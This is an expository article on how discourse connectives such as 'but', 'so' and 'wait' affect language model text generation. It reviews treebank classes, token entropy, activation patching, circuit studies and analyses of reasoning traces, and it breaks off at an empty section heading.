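# Discourse connectives and their effect on language model reasoning, refusals and self-reports

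## What discourse connectives are and how a language model generates text

Discourse connectives are words and phrases, such as "but", "because" and "for example", that mark how one stretch of text relates to another. Linguists have long studied them as part of what makes a text coherent. They also matter to research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models generate text one piece at a time, using each piece as input for the next. A "but" at the start of a sentence narrows what can sensibly follow it. This influence might change the conclusion of a line of reasoning, whether a model grants or declines a request, or what a model generates about itself. Researchers have tested the effect on reasoning directly, but the evidence for refusals is mostly indirect, and the evidence for models' statements about themselves is thin.

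### The classes of connectives

A widely used scheme for sorting connectives comes from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Its annotators marked each connective, the two passages it joins (its "arguments") and the relation between them. *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB* (Prasad, Webber and Lee, 2018) described a third version that would expand the collection from about 40,000 relations to about 53,000. Prasad, Webber and colleagues released it in March 2019 as *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*. Every version has the same four top-level classes: temporal, contingency, comparison and expansion. These classes divide into finer relations, five of which matter most for language models.

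| Relation | Top-level class | What the connective marks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Contingency | One situation brings about the other | The road was icy, so the bus was late. |
| Condition | Contingency | One situation would bring about the other | If the road is icy, the bus will be late. |
| Contrast | Comparison | Two things differ in some shared property | The bus takes an hour, whereas the train takes twenty minutes. |
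| Concession | Comparison | One passage raises an expectation and the other denies it | The road was icy, but the bus was on time. |
| Instantiation | Expansion | One passage gives an instance of the other | Several services ran late; for example, the first bus came at noon. |

Concession has the most complex structure of the five. The *PDTB annotation manual* for the treebank's second version defines it as a relation in which one passage describes a situation A that normally causes C, while the other describes a situation B that implies not-C. In the bus example, A is the icy road, C is a late bus and B is the bus arriving on time. The sentence never mentions a late bus, so the reader has to infer C. Contrast doesn't require this inference, because neither passage creates an expectation about the other.

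Condition also differs from the other relations in what the writer asserts. A writer who joins two statements with "because" or "but" normally asserts both of them, while a writer who joins them with "if" asserts neither. An experimenter who swaps "because" for "if" therefore changes what the text claims as well as how its parts relate.

Causal words can link a cause to its effect or evidence to a conclusion. In "the road was icy, so the bus was late", the ice delayed the bus. In "the bus stop is still crowded, so the bus must be late", the crowd is evidence that the bus is late but didn't delay it. The treebank's third version has separate labels for these uses, "cause" and "cause+belief", in a list of relations that *GDTB* (2024) reproduces. When a language model works through a problem, it mostly uses "so" and "therefore" in the second way.

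These labels apply to particular uses of a word. "Since" can mark a cause or a point in time, and "but" can mark contrast or concession. *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, from LDC, the consortium that distributes the treebank, labels a "But" as concession in a passage where small businesses get affordable insurance rates and then wake up to a nightmare. Experiments on language models often use fixed word lists instead. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (Park and Lei, 2026) sorts connectives into ten classes. It puts "but" and "however" under contrast and "although" and "nevertheless" under concession, and leaves out "and" and "or" as too ambiguous. Below, "contrastive connective" covers both contrast and concession, because a word list cannot separate them reliably. "Causal connective" covers words such as "because", "so" and "therefore".

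"Wait" and "hmm" don't count as connectives under the treebank's scheme. Its guidelines, as *eRST* (2024) describes them, admit only conjunctions, prepositional phrases and adverbs, and "wait" at the start of a sentence is none of these. Researchers study it alongside connectives because of how it functions in model-written text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) groups "wait" with "however" and "unless" as words that indicate a contrast or a shift when a model works through mathematics. "Hmm" tends to function similarly. When used this way, "wait", "hmm", "but" and "however" can usefully be called "correction markers", because they tend to introduce a second look at what the model has just written.

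### What people infer from a connective

*Isolating the extra-logical features of but and so* (Larralde, Moyer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Camille has a lab meeting and he is running late." Replacing "and" with "but" or "so" leaves the two stated facts unchanged but affects what a reader infers. With "but", a reader will probably infer that people expect Camille at the meeting and that he is not there yet. With "so", the meeting becomes the reason he is late, presumably for something else, and he may be in it now.

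Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the added inference is part of what the sentence claims. Paul Grice held that words like "but" trigger the inference without affecting whether the sentence is true. Kent Bach replied that the inference is a second claim, which can be false even when the rest of the sentence is true. For example, someone can accept that Camille has a meeting and is late but deny that one caused the other. Bach's point is easier to accept for "so" than for "but". On either view, the connective does not change the two facts it joins.

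Readers can infer more than "and" expresses. *DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025), a test of how well models follow long texts, includes a sentence in which a boom in sisal, a plant fibre, ended "and" the city of Mérida became sleepier. The correct label for the relation is causal. Readers can infer the cause from the events described, and "so" would only have made it explicit.

Larralde and colleagues used sentences with almost no content to separate the effect of the connective from the effect of content. They showed 80 English speakers a three-letter word such as BET, then asked them to judge whether a sentence about its letters, such as "There is a B but there is no T", was true or false. The sentence came in two halves, with the connective at the end of the first, and participants pressed a key to move on. They spent an average of 1,122 milliseconds on first halves ending in "and",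 compared with 1,161 for both "but" and "so". In a second experiment, with 80 participants, the three-letter word came last, so they couldn't judge the sentence while reading it. The averages were 857 milliseconds for "and", 903 for "but" and 910 for "so".

Those gaps are small, and word frequency might account for some of them, since "and" is more than five times as common in American English as "but". The researchers doubt this because all three words are very common. Reading times for the second half of the sentence are better evidence, because word frequency explains them poorly. Readers normally slow down at a negation there ("there is no T"). After "but" they did not, and they took unusually long to read an affirmative second half ("but there is a T"). Apparently they had begun looking for a contrast as soon as they saw "but". The choice of connective had no detectable effect on the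 accuracy of their verdicts in the first experiment. In the second, "but" lowered accuracy slightly, mainly where no contrast followed.

### Generating text one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can either pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes sampling more likely to draw less probable tokens.

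Suppose a model is asked how many posts a 3-metre fence has if there is one at each end and one at every metre between. It has written "The answer is 3", which is wrong because the fence needs 4. If the next token is "Therefore", a likely continuation is "the fence needs 3 posts", whereas after "But" it might be "there is also a post at the start, which makes 4." After a correct answer, "But" could just as naturally introduce a mistaken objection.

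How undecided the model is at such a point has a standard measure, token entropy. If the model gives the V tokens in its vocabulary the probabilities p₁ to p_V, the entropy at that position is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V).

If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.98 and two other digits 0.01 each after "The answer is", the entropy is about 0.11, using natural logarithms. If it gives "Therefore" 0.4, "But" 0.3, "So" 0.2 and "Wait" 0.1 after "The answer is 3.", the entropy is about 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options.

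The second situation is rarer. Wang and colleagues measured entropy over more than a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model produced on problems from a mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth. As they point out, entropy is a property of the position, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next.

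Researchers call a token that a model picks under high entropy a "forking token", because different picks may lead to different continuations. But a model that is evenly split between "but" and "however" has an entropy of 0.69, enough for the top fifth in that sample, even though both words could well lead to the same continuation.

Developers train many current models, called reasoning models, to write out a long stretch of working before the final answer. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The model generates it like any other text, so a "But" in the middle becomes part of the input for everything after it. Two simple ways for researchers to intervene in this process are prefilling and resampling. Prefilling means writing the first part of the model's output and letting the model continue from there. Resampling means generating many continuations from one point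 and counting how often each outcome occurs.

Besides a number, the outcome can be a refusal, in which the model declines a request, or an over-refusal, in which it declines a harmless one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen process on a computer. It can also be a self-report, a statement the model makes about itself, such as how confident it is.

### Where a connective can occur

A connective can appear in the user's prompt. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) used prompts about made-up things to test whether models draw the right inference from a connective. If a speaker prefers wugs to daxes "because I hate leafy vegetables", then wugs are not leafy vegetables. If the speaker says "although" instead of "because", then they are. A model that changes its answer here has interpreted the sentence correctly, so users often want a model to be sensitive to a single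 word in a prompt.

An experimenter can also force a connective into the model's own output by prefilling. Adding "But" after "The answer is 3." shows how the model continues from that word, whether or not it would have written it unaided. If the model would almost never produce the forced text, its continuation is a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

Cause and effect are hardest to tell apart in ordinary use, when the model generates the connective itself. If traces containing "But" reach the right answer more often, the word might have triggered a useful check. It is also possible that the earlier text already contained the basis for an objection, making both "But" and the correction more likely. Counting words in finished traces cannot distinguish between these explanations.

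### What it takes to show that a connective causes an outcome

A test of a connective's effect must hold the preceding text fixed, change only the connective and let the model continue. Any difference in the continuation then comes from the connective or from chance. Swapping connectives within one class helps show why the word matters. If the effect comes from the relation that the connective marks, replacing "but" with "however" should change the continuation much less than replacing it with "therefore".

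Any change to a text might disturb what follows, so the experiment also needs a change of equal size somewhere else. Park and Lei made this comparison by replacing one connective in a chain of reasoning and, separately, one non-connective token from a similarly high-entropy position. Replacing the connective derailed correct chains nearly twice as often. The match was imperfect because they replaced connectives with other connectives but replaced the other tokens with random ones. This probably made the difference smaller, since a random token should damage a sentence more than a plausible connective does.

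Chance is the remaining problem. Suppose that a model, continuing from "Therefore" in the fence problem, ends with 3 posts in 90 runs out of 100. Take two single runs from that same point, with no edit at all, and they will disagree about whether the answer is 3 in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An experimenter who compared one run after "Therefore" with one run after "But", and found a changed answer in 20% of cases, would have found almost nothing. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, but it follows only one path, and where two tokens are nearly tied a trivial edit can tip the model from one path to the other. Resampling gives a firmer answer. These invented figures show what a convincing result would look like:

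| Text before the continuation | Runs out of 100 that end with 3 posts |
|---|---|
| "The answer is 3. Therefore" | 90 |
| The same text, sampled again | 87 |
| "The result is 3. Therefore" | 88 |
| "The answer is 3. But" | 40 |

Changing the connective moves the count by 50, compared with 3 for sampling again and 2 for changing a different word. Even an effect of that size may matter little if the model rarely writes the word. The 50-point difference shifts the overall rate of wrong answers by 0.05 percentage points if the model picks "But" over "Therefore" at that point once in a thousand runs, and by 15 points if it picks "But" three times in ten.

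## How a model reads a connective

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer adds a long list of numbers, its activations, to a running total. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP processes each position separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the running total at the last position. A "yet" ten words back can affect the next word only if attention heads carry information forward from it. They don't carry information backward, so the activations at "yet" reflect only that word and the text before it.

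Researchers can measure whether a connective changes a model's predictions without examining the model's internals. *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal* (Cong, Chersoni and colleagues, 2023) measured surprisal in passages where a concessive or contrastive connective could reverse the expected event. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word. It can show that a prediction has changed but not which part of the model changed it, so researchers use activation patching to find that part.

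### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter goes through these steps:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
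4. See whether "Paris" has gained on "Rome".
5. Repeat for the other layers, positions or components of interest.

If "Paris" becomes more likely, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. The test can't show how the model represents the language of the prompt, because both prompts are in English. Connectives suit this design because an experimenter can swap "so" for "yet" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. But patching will miss any component that responds the same way to both words, such as one that detects the start of a new clause.

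Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether they are necessary for it. Suppose two attention heads both carry information about "yet" to the last position, and either is enough. Restoring either head would bring back the right answer, but disrupting only one would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real models contain such backup heads, which usually make up for part of the loss. A component can therefore be important even if disrupting it has only a weak effect.

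### "So" and "yet" in the middle of a sentence

In *For What Reason?* (July 2026), Bhattacharyya and Wein applied this method to two opposed relations, causation and antithesis. They gave models sentences with a missing word and asked them to choose between "able" and "unable". After "John studied hard, so he was", the answer is "able". If "yet" replaces "so", the answer is "unable". A model could pass that test by pairing "so" with "able", so they added sentences where the pairing is reversed. In a sentence about whether someone who breaks rules can join the team, the answer is "unable" after "so" and "able" after "yet". Adding "not" to the first clause reverses the answers again.

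The dataset was small, with 130 ChatGPT-generated examples for training simple classifiers on the models' activations and 30 more for testing, which the researchers checked by hand. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 0.96 and Mistral-7B scored 0.80 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The researchers patched only sentences that the model had answered correctly.

They measured the effect through the model's token scores, known as logits. Let LD be the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable". The effect of a patch is then

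(LD after the patch − LD of the original run) / (LD of the other run − LD of the original run).

Suppose LD is −3 with "yet" and 5 with "so". If copying one activation from the "so" run into the "yet" run raises LD to 1, the effect is 4/8, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means that copying the activation did not change LD, and 1 means that it moved LD all the way to its value in the "so" run.

In Llama, patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" could change the answer in the early-to-middle layers but not in later ones. At the final position, patching a whole layer's output had little effect in the lower layers but flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. Patching MLP outputs had little effect at either position. The simplest explanation is that the early layers encode the relation at the connective and attention heads move the result to the final position by about the middle of the network,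 so later changes at the connective no longer affect the answer.

Bhattacharyya and Wein go further and describe the higher layers as passive, arguing that patches there cannot reverse the answer. This may be true of patches to individual attention outputs, but it can't be true of patches to the full running total at the final position. The model computes its prediction from that total, so copying it from another run at the last layer must also copy that run's answer.

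The transfer from one position to the other is also inferred from separate patches. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally cannot test whether a component has the same effect once something upstream of it changes. They tested this on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small by changing two attention heads together. The downstream head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the usual assumption that the effect stays the same held up well there. Bhattacharyya and Wein didn't run such a joint test for "so" and "yet".

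They did find that some layers favour one answer regardless of which is correct. For each layer, they took the dot product of its attention output with the direction that separates the logits of the two answers. In sentences with positive verbs, layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable", and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly towards "able". These biases relate to the answer words rather than the connective. Comparing the "so" and "yet" runs cancels out any push that is equally strong in both, which is a good reason to trust patching over measurements from either run alone.

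### The connections that carry a relation

In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for the connections between a model's components that matter for each of 13 discourse relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank. Researchers call such a set of connections a circuit. The model had to complete "Bob is hungry, so" or "Bob is hungry, but" by choosing between two endings, such as "he goes to the canteen" and "the canteen is closed".

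Each original connective had five substitutes, and GPT-4o-mini wrote an ending to fit each one. This produced 27,754 items from four collections of annotated text: the treebank, a newer collection that follows the same scheme, and two that use different schemes, RST and SDRT. One of the researchers checked 40 of the generated endings and found them all coherent.

They studied GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model that was poor at this task. After training on the question format alone, it picked the right ending 46% of the time with original connectives and 58% with substitutes, where guessing would give 50%. Further training on separate examples of the task raised both figures to 80%. The circuits therefore show how a model can process connectives after training on the task, and GPT-2 without that training may process them differently or barely at all.

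Patching every connection separately would have been slow, so Miao and Kan used a shortcut called attribution patching. Let M be the model's score for one answer over the other. Let a be an activation in one run, and a + δ the same activation in the other run. Full patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates this difference as δ times the slope of M at a. This takes only a few passes through the model to cover all connections.

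The estimate is poor where M curves sharply between the two points. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component, so inspecting that component won't reveal it. Miao and Kan may therefore have ranked some connections wrongly. Their main result is safer, because they tested the selected connections by actually patching them.

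About 200 connections, reportedly 0.2% of the model, restored around 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending. Random sets of that size restored almost nothing. A circuit for a different task, identifying who receives an object in a sentence about two people, levelled off at about 50%, so roughly half of the effect may not be specific to discourse relations.

The circuits for any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, compared with about 20 shared with the circuit about two people. But overlap did not predict how well the circuit for one relation worked on another (correlation −0.007). GPT-2 apparently uses many of the same connections to handle "but" and "because", with no sign of a separate module for each.

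Circuits from the treebank also worked on the other three collections, and with about 200 connections they nearly matched circuits found directly in those collections. SDRT was the hardest, at 50% after 100 connections. Unlike the treebank's Wall Street Journal articles, its texts are chat logs from players of the board game Catan. One failure involved "yay!!!!!" followed by "because" and "I don't care who wins now".

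A weakness in the data makes it harder to tell what the circuits compute. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini recommended that endings for contrastive connectives include negation or another signal of contrast. The trained model could have learned to match "but" with whichever ending sounds negative, without identifying the expectation being denied. Miao and Kan found considerable overlap between their circuits and one for predicting negative words, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

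Bhattacharyya and Wein also looked for circuits, using a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points, which should make it more accurate. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked connections, 51% were the same with and without worked examples in the prompt. For sentences with negative verbs, 33.9% were the same. They describe the shared connections as a stable core, but adding a few examples also replaced about half of the list, even though the question had not changed.

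### What follows from the connective alone

In both tasks, the model can draw on familiar facts, such as that hungry people go to canteens and that people who study tend to pass. Brubaker and colleagues removed most of that help in WUGNECTIVES, their test with made-up words. They wrote 740 statements with 41 connectives and put each into 12 differently worded prompts, making 8,880 items. They tested 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

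| Relation | Example | Correct inference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Because I love fruits, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are fruits. | 13 of 17 models at least 5 points above chance |
| Instantiation | I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice. | Daxes are wugs. | Most models at chance, the best at 82% |
| Time order | Daxday happened once Wugfest took place. | Wugfest started first. | Wide variation between models |
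| Concession | Although I hate fruits, I prefer wugs to daxes. | Wugs are fruits. | All models at chance |

Models did worst on concession. They often scored below chance when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, so their errors were systematic. A model that read "although" as "because" would conclude that someone who hates fruits prefers wugs because they aren't fruits, and would be wrong every time. Some models may have done this part of the time. The frequency of a connective in a large collection of web text did not explain the scores.

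Some of the errors may be reasonable readings. Brubaker and colleagues point out that a person who loves tall buildings but prefers Austin to New York isn't denying that Austin has tall buildings. They tried to avoid this problem by using properties that a thing either has or lacks, but conceded that few properties are so clear-cut. When they replaced the invented words with real ones, such as mangos and kale, scores rose for every relation, though least for concession. The real facts agreed with the right answers, so the smaller gain suggests that the connective itself was causing difficulty.

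Llama-3-8B did well with "yet", although the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 17, was at chance on concession. The two tasks require different skills, and success on the first doesn't guarantee success on the second. To complete "John studied hard, yet he was", a model can take the expected outcome and reverse it. With wugs there is no expected outcome to start from, and the model has to work backwards from the speaker's preference to a fact about an unknown thing.

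The best model overall was a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, but it too struggled with concession. Its lead may be due to writing out its reasoning before answering, since the experimenters read the other models' answers directly from their token probabilities. All 17 models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models can do.

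### From short sentences to long reasoning

The patching results are good evidence that activations at the connective help cause the prediction in short English sentences with two permitted answers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. The connective was already in the prompt in these experiments, so they don't show which internal features lead a model to write "wait". The researchers also measured only the immediate choice of answer. Hundreds of tokens may follow a "But" in a reasoning trace, and much of its influence on the conclusion could come through them. A patch scored on the next token would miss that influence.

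In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used patching within chains of reasoning on logic problems, where each step applies a rule to known facts. Models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another and choosing a rule. For each of these decisions, about 3% of the attention heads were enough to restore most of the correct behaviour. But the researchers supplied the reasoning text and scored single decisions within it, none of which was a choice of connective.

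The gap is wider for refusals because neither patching study of connectives includes a request that a model might decline. When a model writes "I'm unable to help with that", it is telling the user that it won't help, and its safety training affects whether it writes this. The connections that link "yet" to "unable" in "yet she was unable to join the team", which describes a person, might play no part in producing "unable" in a refusal.

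## How a model chooses which connective to write

A model writes its own connectives as it works through a problem, and its choice of connective can matter only if another was reasonably likely. Researchers have therefore first looked for the points where several next words were plausible, then examined which words appear there.

### Entropy at connectives

Wang and colleagues set the threshold for a forking token at an entropy of 0.672, the cut-off for the top fifth of tokens. They then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however", "thus", "since" and "because", along with "suppose", "assume" and "define", which open a step in a derivation but aren't connectives. The 100 with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, where the earlier text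 leaves little choice.

They then changed the temperature at forking tokens while leaving it at 1 everywhere else, and did the reverse for comparison. Temperature works by dividing every token's score by a number T before the software converts the scores into probabilities. A T of 0.5 has the effect of squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, and a T of 2 does the same with square roots. Here is what that does to the two invented positions from the fence problem:

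| Position | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "The answer is 3.": Therefore / But / So / Wait | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3% | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% | 33 / 28 / 23 / 16% |
| After "The answer is": 3 / two other digits | 99.98 / 0.01 / 0.01% | 98 / 1 / 1% | 83 / 8 / 8% |

Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising the temperature at forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense.

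Some of this would happen regardless of what forking tokens do, because raising the temperature at a settled position mainly adds mistakes and lowering it changes almost nothing, as the second row shows. The drop in scores when the researchers lowered the temperature at forking tokens alone is more informative, because it means the less likely words there must sometimes have been useful. But the threshold selected every undecided position, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from connectives.

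Park and Lei measured connectives separately, using two small models and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles. They sorted all the tokens by entropy and counted how many of the most uncertain ones were connectives.

| Group of tokens | Connectives in Gemma-3-4b-it | Connectives in Phi-4-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 4.05% | 6.73% |
| Top 10% by entropy | 18.42% (4.6 times as common) | 18.58% (2.8 times) |
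| Top 5% | 22.85% (5.6 times) | 18.17% (2.7 times) |
| Top 1% | 23.37% (5.8 times) | 13.54% (2.0 times) |

In Gemma, 41% of connectives had an entropy above 1, compared with 7% of other tokens and 1% of numbers. The ratio of connectives to other tokens was smaller in Phi, at 57% to 23%, and 43% of quantifiers such as "all" and "some" were also above 1.

So connectives are overrepresented among high-entropy tokens, but they made up less than a quarter of the tokens in each high-entropy group. The word list is also broad, including "then", "when", "also" and "such as", which often have little to do with the direction of an argument.

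In most of the high-entropy cases, at least one other connective was among the model's five most likely tokens. Park and Lei take this as a sign that the model is considering several divergent lines of reasoning. The other connective may be a near-synonym, though, so that conclusion seems premature. Their experiment on replacing connectives is better evidence on this point than the entropy figures, because it tests the consequences of the choice.

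All of these measurements come from mathematics and logic problems, so they don't show how uncertain models are when choosing connectives in refusals or self-reports.

### Entropy without a choice of direction

Suppose a model has worked out that the fence needs 4 posts and is about to write its conclusion. It gives "The" a probability of 0.5, "So" 0.25 and "Thus" 0.25. The entropy is 1.04, well above the threshold for a forking token, yet all three words lead to "the fence needs 4 posts".

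Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give an exact way to separate the different kinds of uncertainty at such a position. Let s be the probability that the next token is a connective or a piece of formatting. Then

H = H_b(s) + s × H_S + (1 − s) × H_C.

H_b(s) is the uncertainty about whether the next token is a connective or formatting token, H_S is the uncertainty about which one it is if so, and H_C is the uncertainty about which other token it is if not. In the fence example, s is 0.5 and the three terms are 0.69, 0.35 and 0, so none of the entropy comes from uncertainty about the content.

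They applied this to models with up to 3 billion parameters, using a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, they measured entropy at each position in worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Uncertainty about connectives and formatting accounted for 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. When the model wrote its own solutions, the share was 35%. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, none of which had reasoning training, it was 3% or less. Some of the high-entropy tokens in a reasoning model's output therefore mark places where the model could have phrased a transition differently.

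Even so, the connective carries information about what comes next. Papamichalis and Ruane estimated, in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, that it gives 0.81 nats (1.16 bits) of information about the first content token after it, slightly more than the outcome of a fair coin toss. Some of this probably comes from grammar and habit, because different words tend to follow "because" and "therefore" whatever the conclusion. The estimate also covers only the first content token, so it can't show whether a different connective would have changed the final answer.

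Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tried to solve the synonym problem by checking whether a different token changes the final answer. In their example, a model is split between "company" and "company's", so entropy is high, but the choice doesn't affect the answer. Their method takes the five highest-entropy positions in a response, swaps in the three most likely alternative tokens at each one in turn, and generates ten continuations from each alternative. A position counts as a fork if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original.

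The task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents referred to the same fact. Three versions of Qwen3-8B produced different forks. One version learned first from explanations written by people and then from rewards for correct answers. Its common forks were words that bear directly on the decision, such as "different", "not" and "annual". The version trained on rewards alone, and another that received parts of the explanations as hints, commonly had forks at words like "but", "if", "because" and "possible". (The quoted words are probably translations, since the documents were from Chinese companies.) Connectives can pass a test that many synonyms should fail, but whether they do depends on the model's training.

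The test also has a weakness: it includes no continuations from the original token. Suppose a model reverses its answer in 40% of continuations, whichever word it continues from. Each alternative then has a 17% chance of crossing the threshold by luck, and the chance that at least one of three alternatives does is 42%. The test would therefore often count a "but" with no influence as a fork. Sampling again from the unchanged text would fix this with modest extra compute.

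Another objection is that most high-entropy tokens may not steer an argument. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for "planning tokens", which belong to phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach" or "but the problem mentions that". They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the top 30% of tokens by entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that top 30% were planning tokens. Many of the rest seemed to reflect variations in phrasing or calculation.

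The 10% figure doesn't measure the share of forks that matter. If planning tokens made up 3% of a text, they could fill at most a tenth of the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, even if every planning token were in that group. The phrase list was also deliberately incomplete, and a lone "But" or "therefore" outside a listed phrase counted as ordinary execution. The finding still shows that high entropy is a poor way to find the turning points of an argument, even if turning points usually have high entropy.

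One training method generates several solutions by branching from an existing one at a few points where the model is uncertain what to write next. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that the highest-entropy tokens tend to be close together, which wastes branches. Spacing the branch points further apart raised the pass rate from 12.0 to as much as 15.3, and choosing them by the entropy of whole sentences worked better still. A sentence is a more natural unit for a decision than a token, since a model can change direction without using a connective.

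Researchers haven't settled what entropy measures in a reasoning trace. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews work that treats high-entropy tokens as points where the model deliberates, as well as work in which discarding them improved accuracy. The safest reading is that a high-entropy connective is worth testing.

### Connectives in correct and incorrect traces

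If the choice of connective matters, correct and incorrect traces might contain different ones. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares correct and incorrect traces from three reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained R1-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B was trained on only about 1,000. Alibaba's training data for QwQ-32B is larger but undisclosed. At every paragraph break, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each possible next word, then averaged these probabilities over the trace.

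| Word after a paragraph break | R1-32B | QwQ-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% / 1.6% | 7.6% / 3.6% | 5.9% / 2.8% |
| So | – | 5.6% / 3.7% | 5.9% / 3.2% |
| But | 3.7% / 7.2% | – | – |
| Alternatively | 3.7% / 9.0% | 7.8% / 17.8% | 10.3% / 18.4% |
| Wait | 15.4% / 25.8% | – | 8.2% / 10.5% |

The first figure in each cell is for correct traces and the second for incorrect ones. A dash means the word was not among the ten the researchers listed for that model.

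"Therefore" was about twice as likely in correct traces in all three models, and "alternatively" about twice as likely in incorrect ones. The result for "but" held for R1-32B and two smaller models in the same series, but the word was not on the list for QwQ-32B or s1.1-32B. Some words on the lists have no obvious link to reasoning. For example, "the" was associated with correct answers in R1-32B and with incorrect ones in QwQ-32B.

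Models may both write "but" and "wait" more often and make more errors when questions are hard, so the words themselves may not cause the errors. The researchers pooled 30 AIME problems, 100 graduate-level science questions and 100 problems from a broader mathematics test, so difficulty varied widely.

A hypothetical example shows how much question difficulty could affect the comparison. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, gets 95 right, and gives "But" a probability of 2% at paragraph breaks. On 100 hard questions, it gets 40 right and gives "But" a probability of 8%. Within each set, "But" is equally likely in correct and incorrect traces. Pooling the two sets, however, gives an average of 3.8% for correct traces and 7.5% for incorrect ones, almost the gap that Hwang and colleagues measured in R1-32B. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same question would remove the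 effect of difficulty.

Even on a single question, a model may make an error, run into a contradiction, write "But", and still fail to find the mistake. In that case the word is a result of the error, and removing it would also remove the model's chance of recovering. "Therefore", by contrast, tends to introduce conclusions, so a trace that reaches its answer without trouble will contain proportionally more of it.

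Hwang and colleagues describe their analyses as correlational. When they banned the words linked to wrong answers, R1-32B and QwQ-32B got worse, which is evidence against the idea that those words cause the errors. The probabilities could still help predict whether a trace is correct, and they correlate with the models' stated confidence.

### "Wait" before and after the answer is settled

Counting every "wait" together also hides differences in how the word is used. Hwang and colleagues cut off traces at successive points, prompted the model for an answer each time, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually rose suddenly. They placed this rise where the average probability over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four.

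They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink". It typically begins "Wait, but actually" and takes the reasoning in a new direction. A "wait" after the jump is a "recall", which typically begins "Wait, but let me double-check" and goes back over an answer the model already favours. A recall can't improve accuracy much when that answer is right, but some checking is reasonable because the model has no answer key.

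Any benefit to the model's reasoning should come from rethinks. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks as R1-32B, but a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to come shortly before a large rise in the probability of the correct answer. This suggests that writing "wait" often is easier to learn than writing it where it helps.

This still doesn't show that a rethink causes the jump. A rethink comes before the jump by definition, and the model may have been about to find the answer anyway. The split also requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers can use it to describe a finished trace, but a model can't use it to decide when to stop checking.

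### What raises the probability of "wait" inside the model

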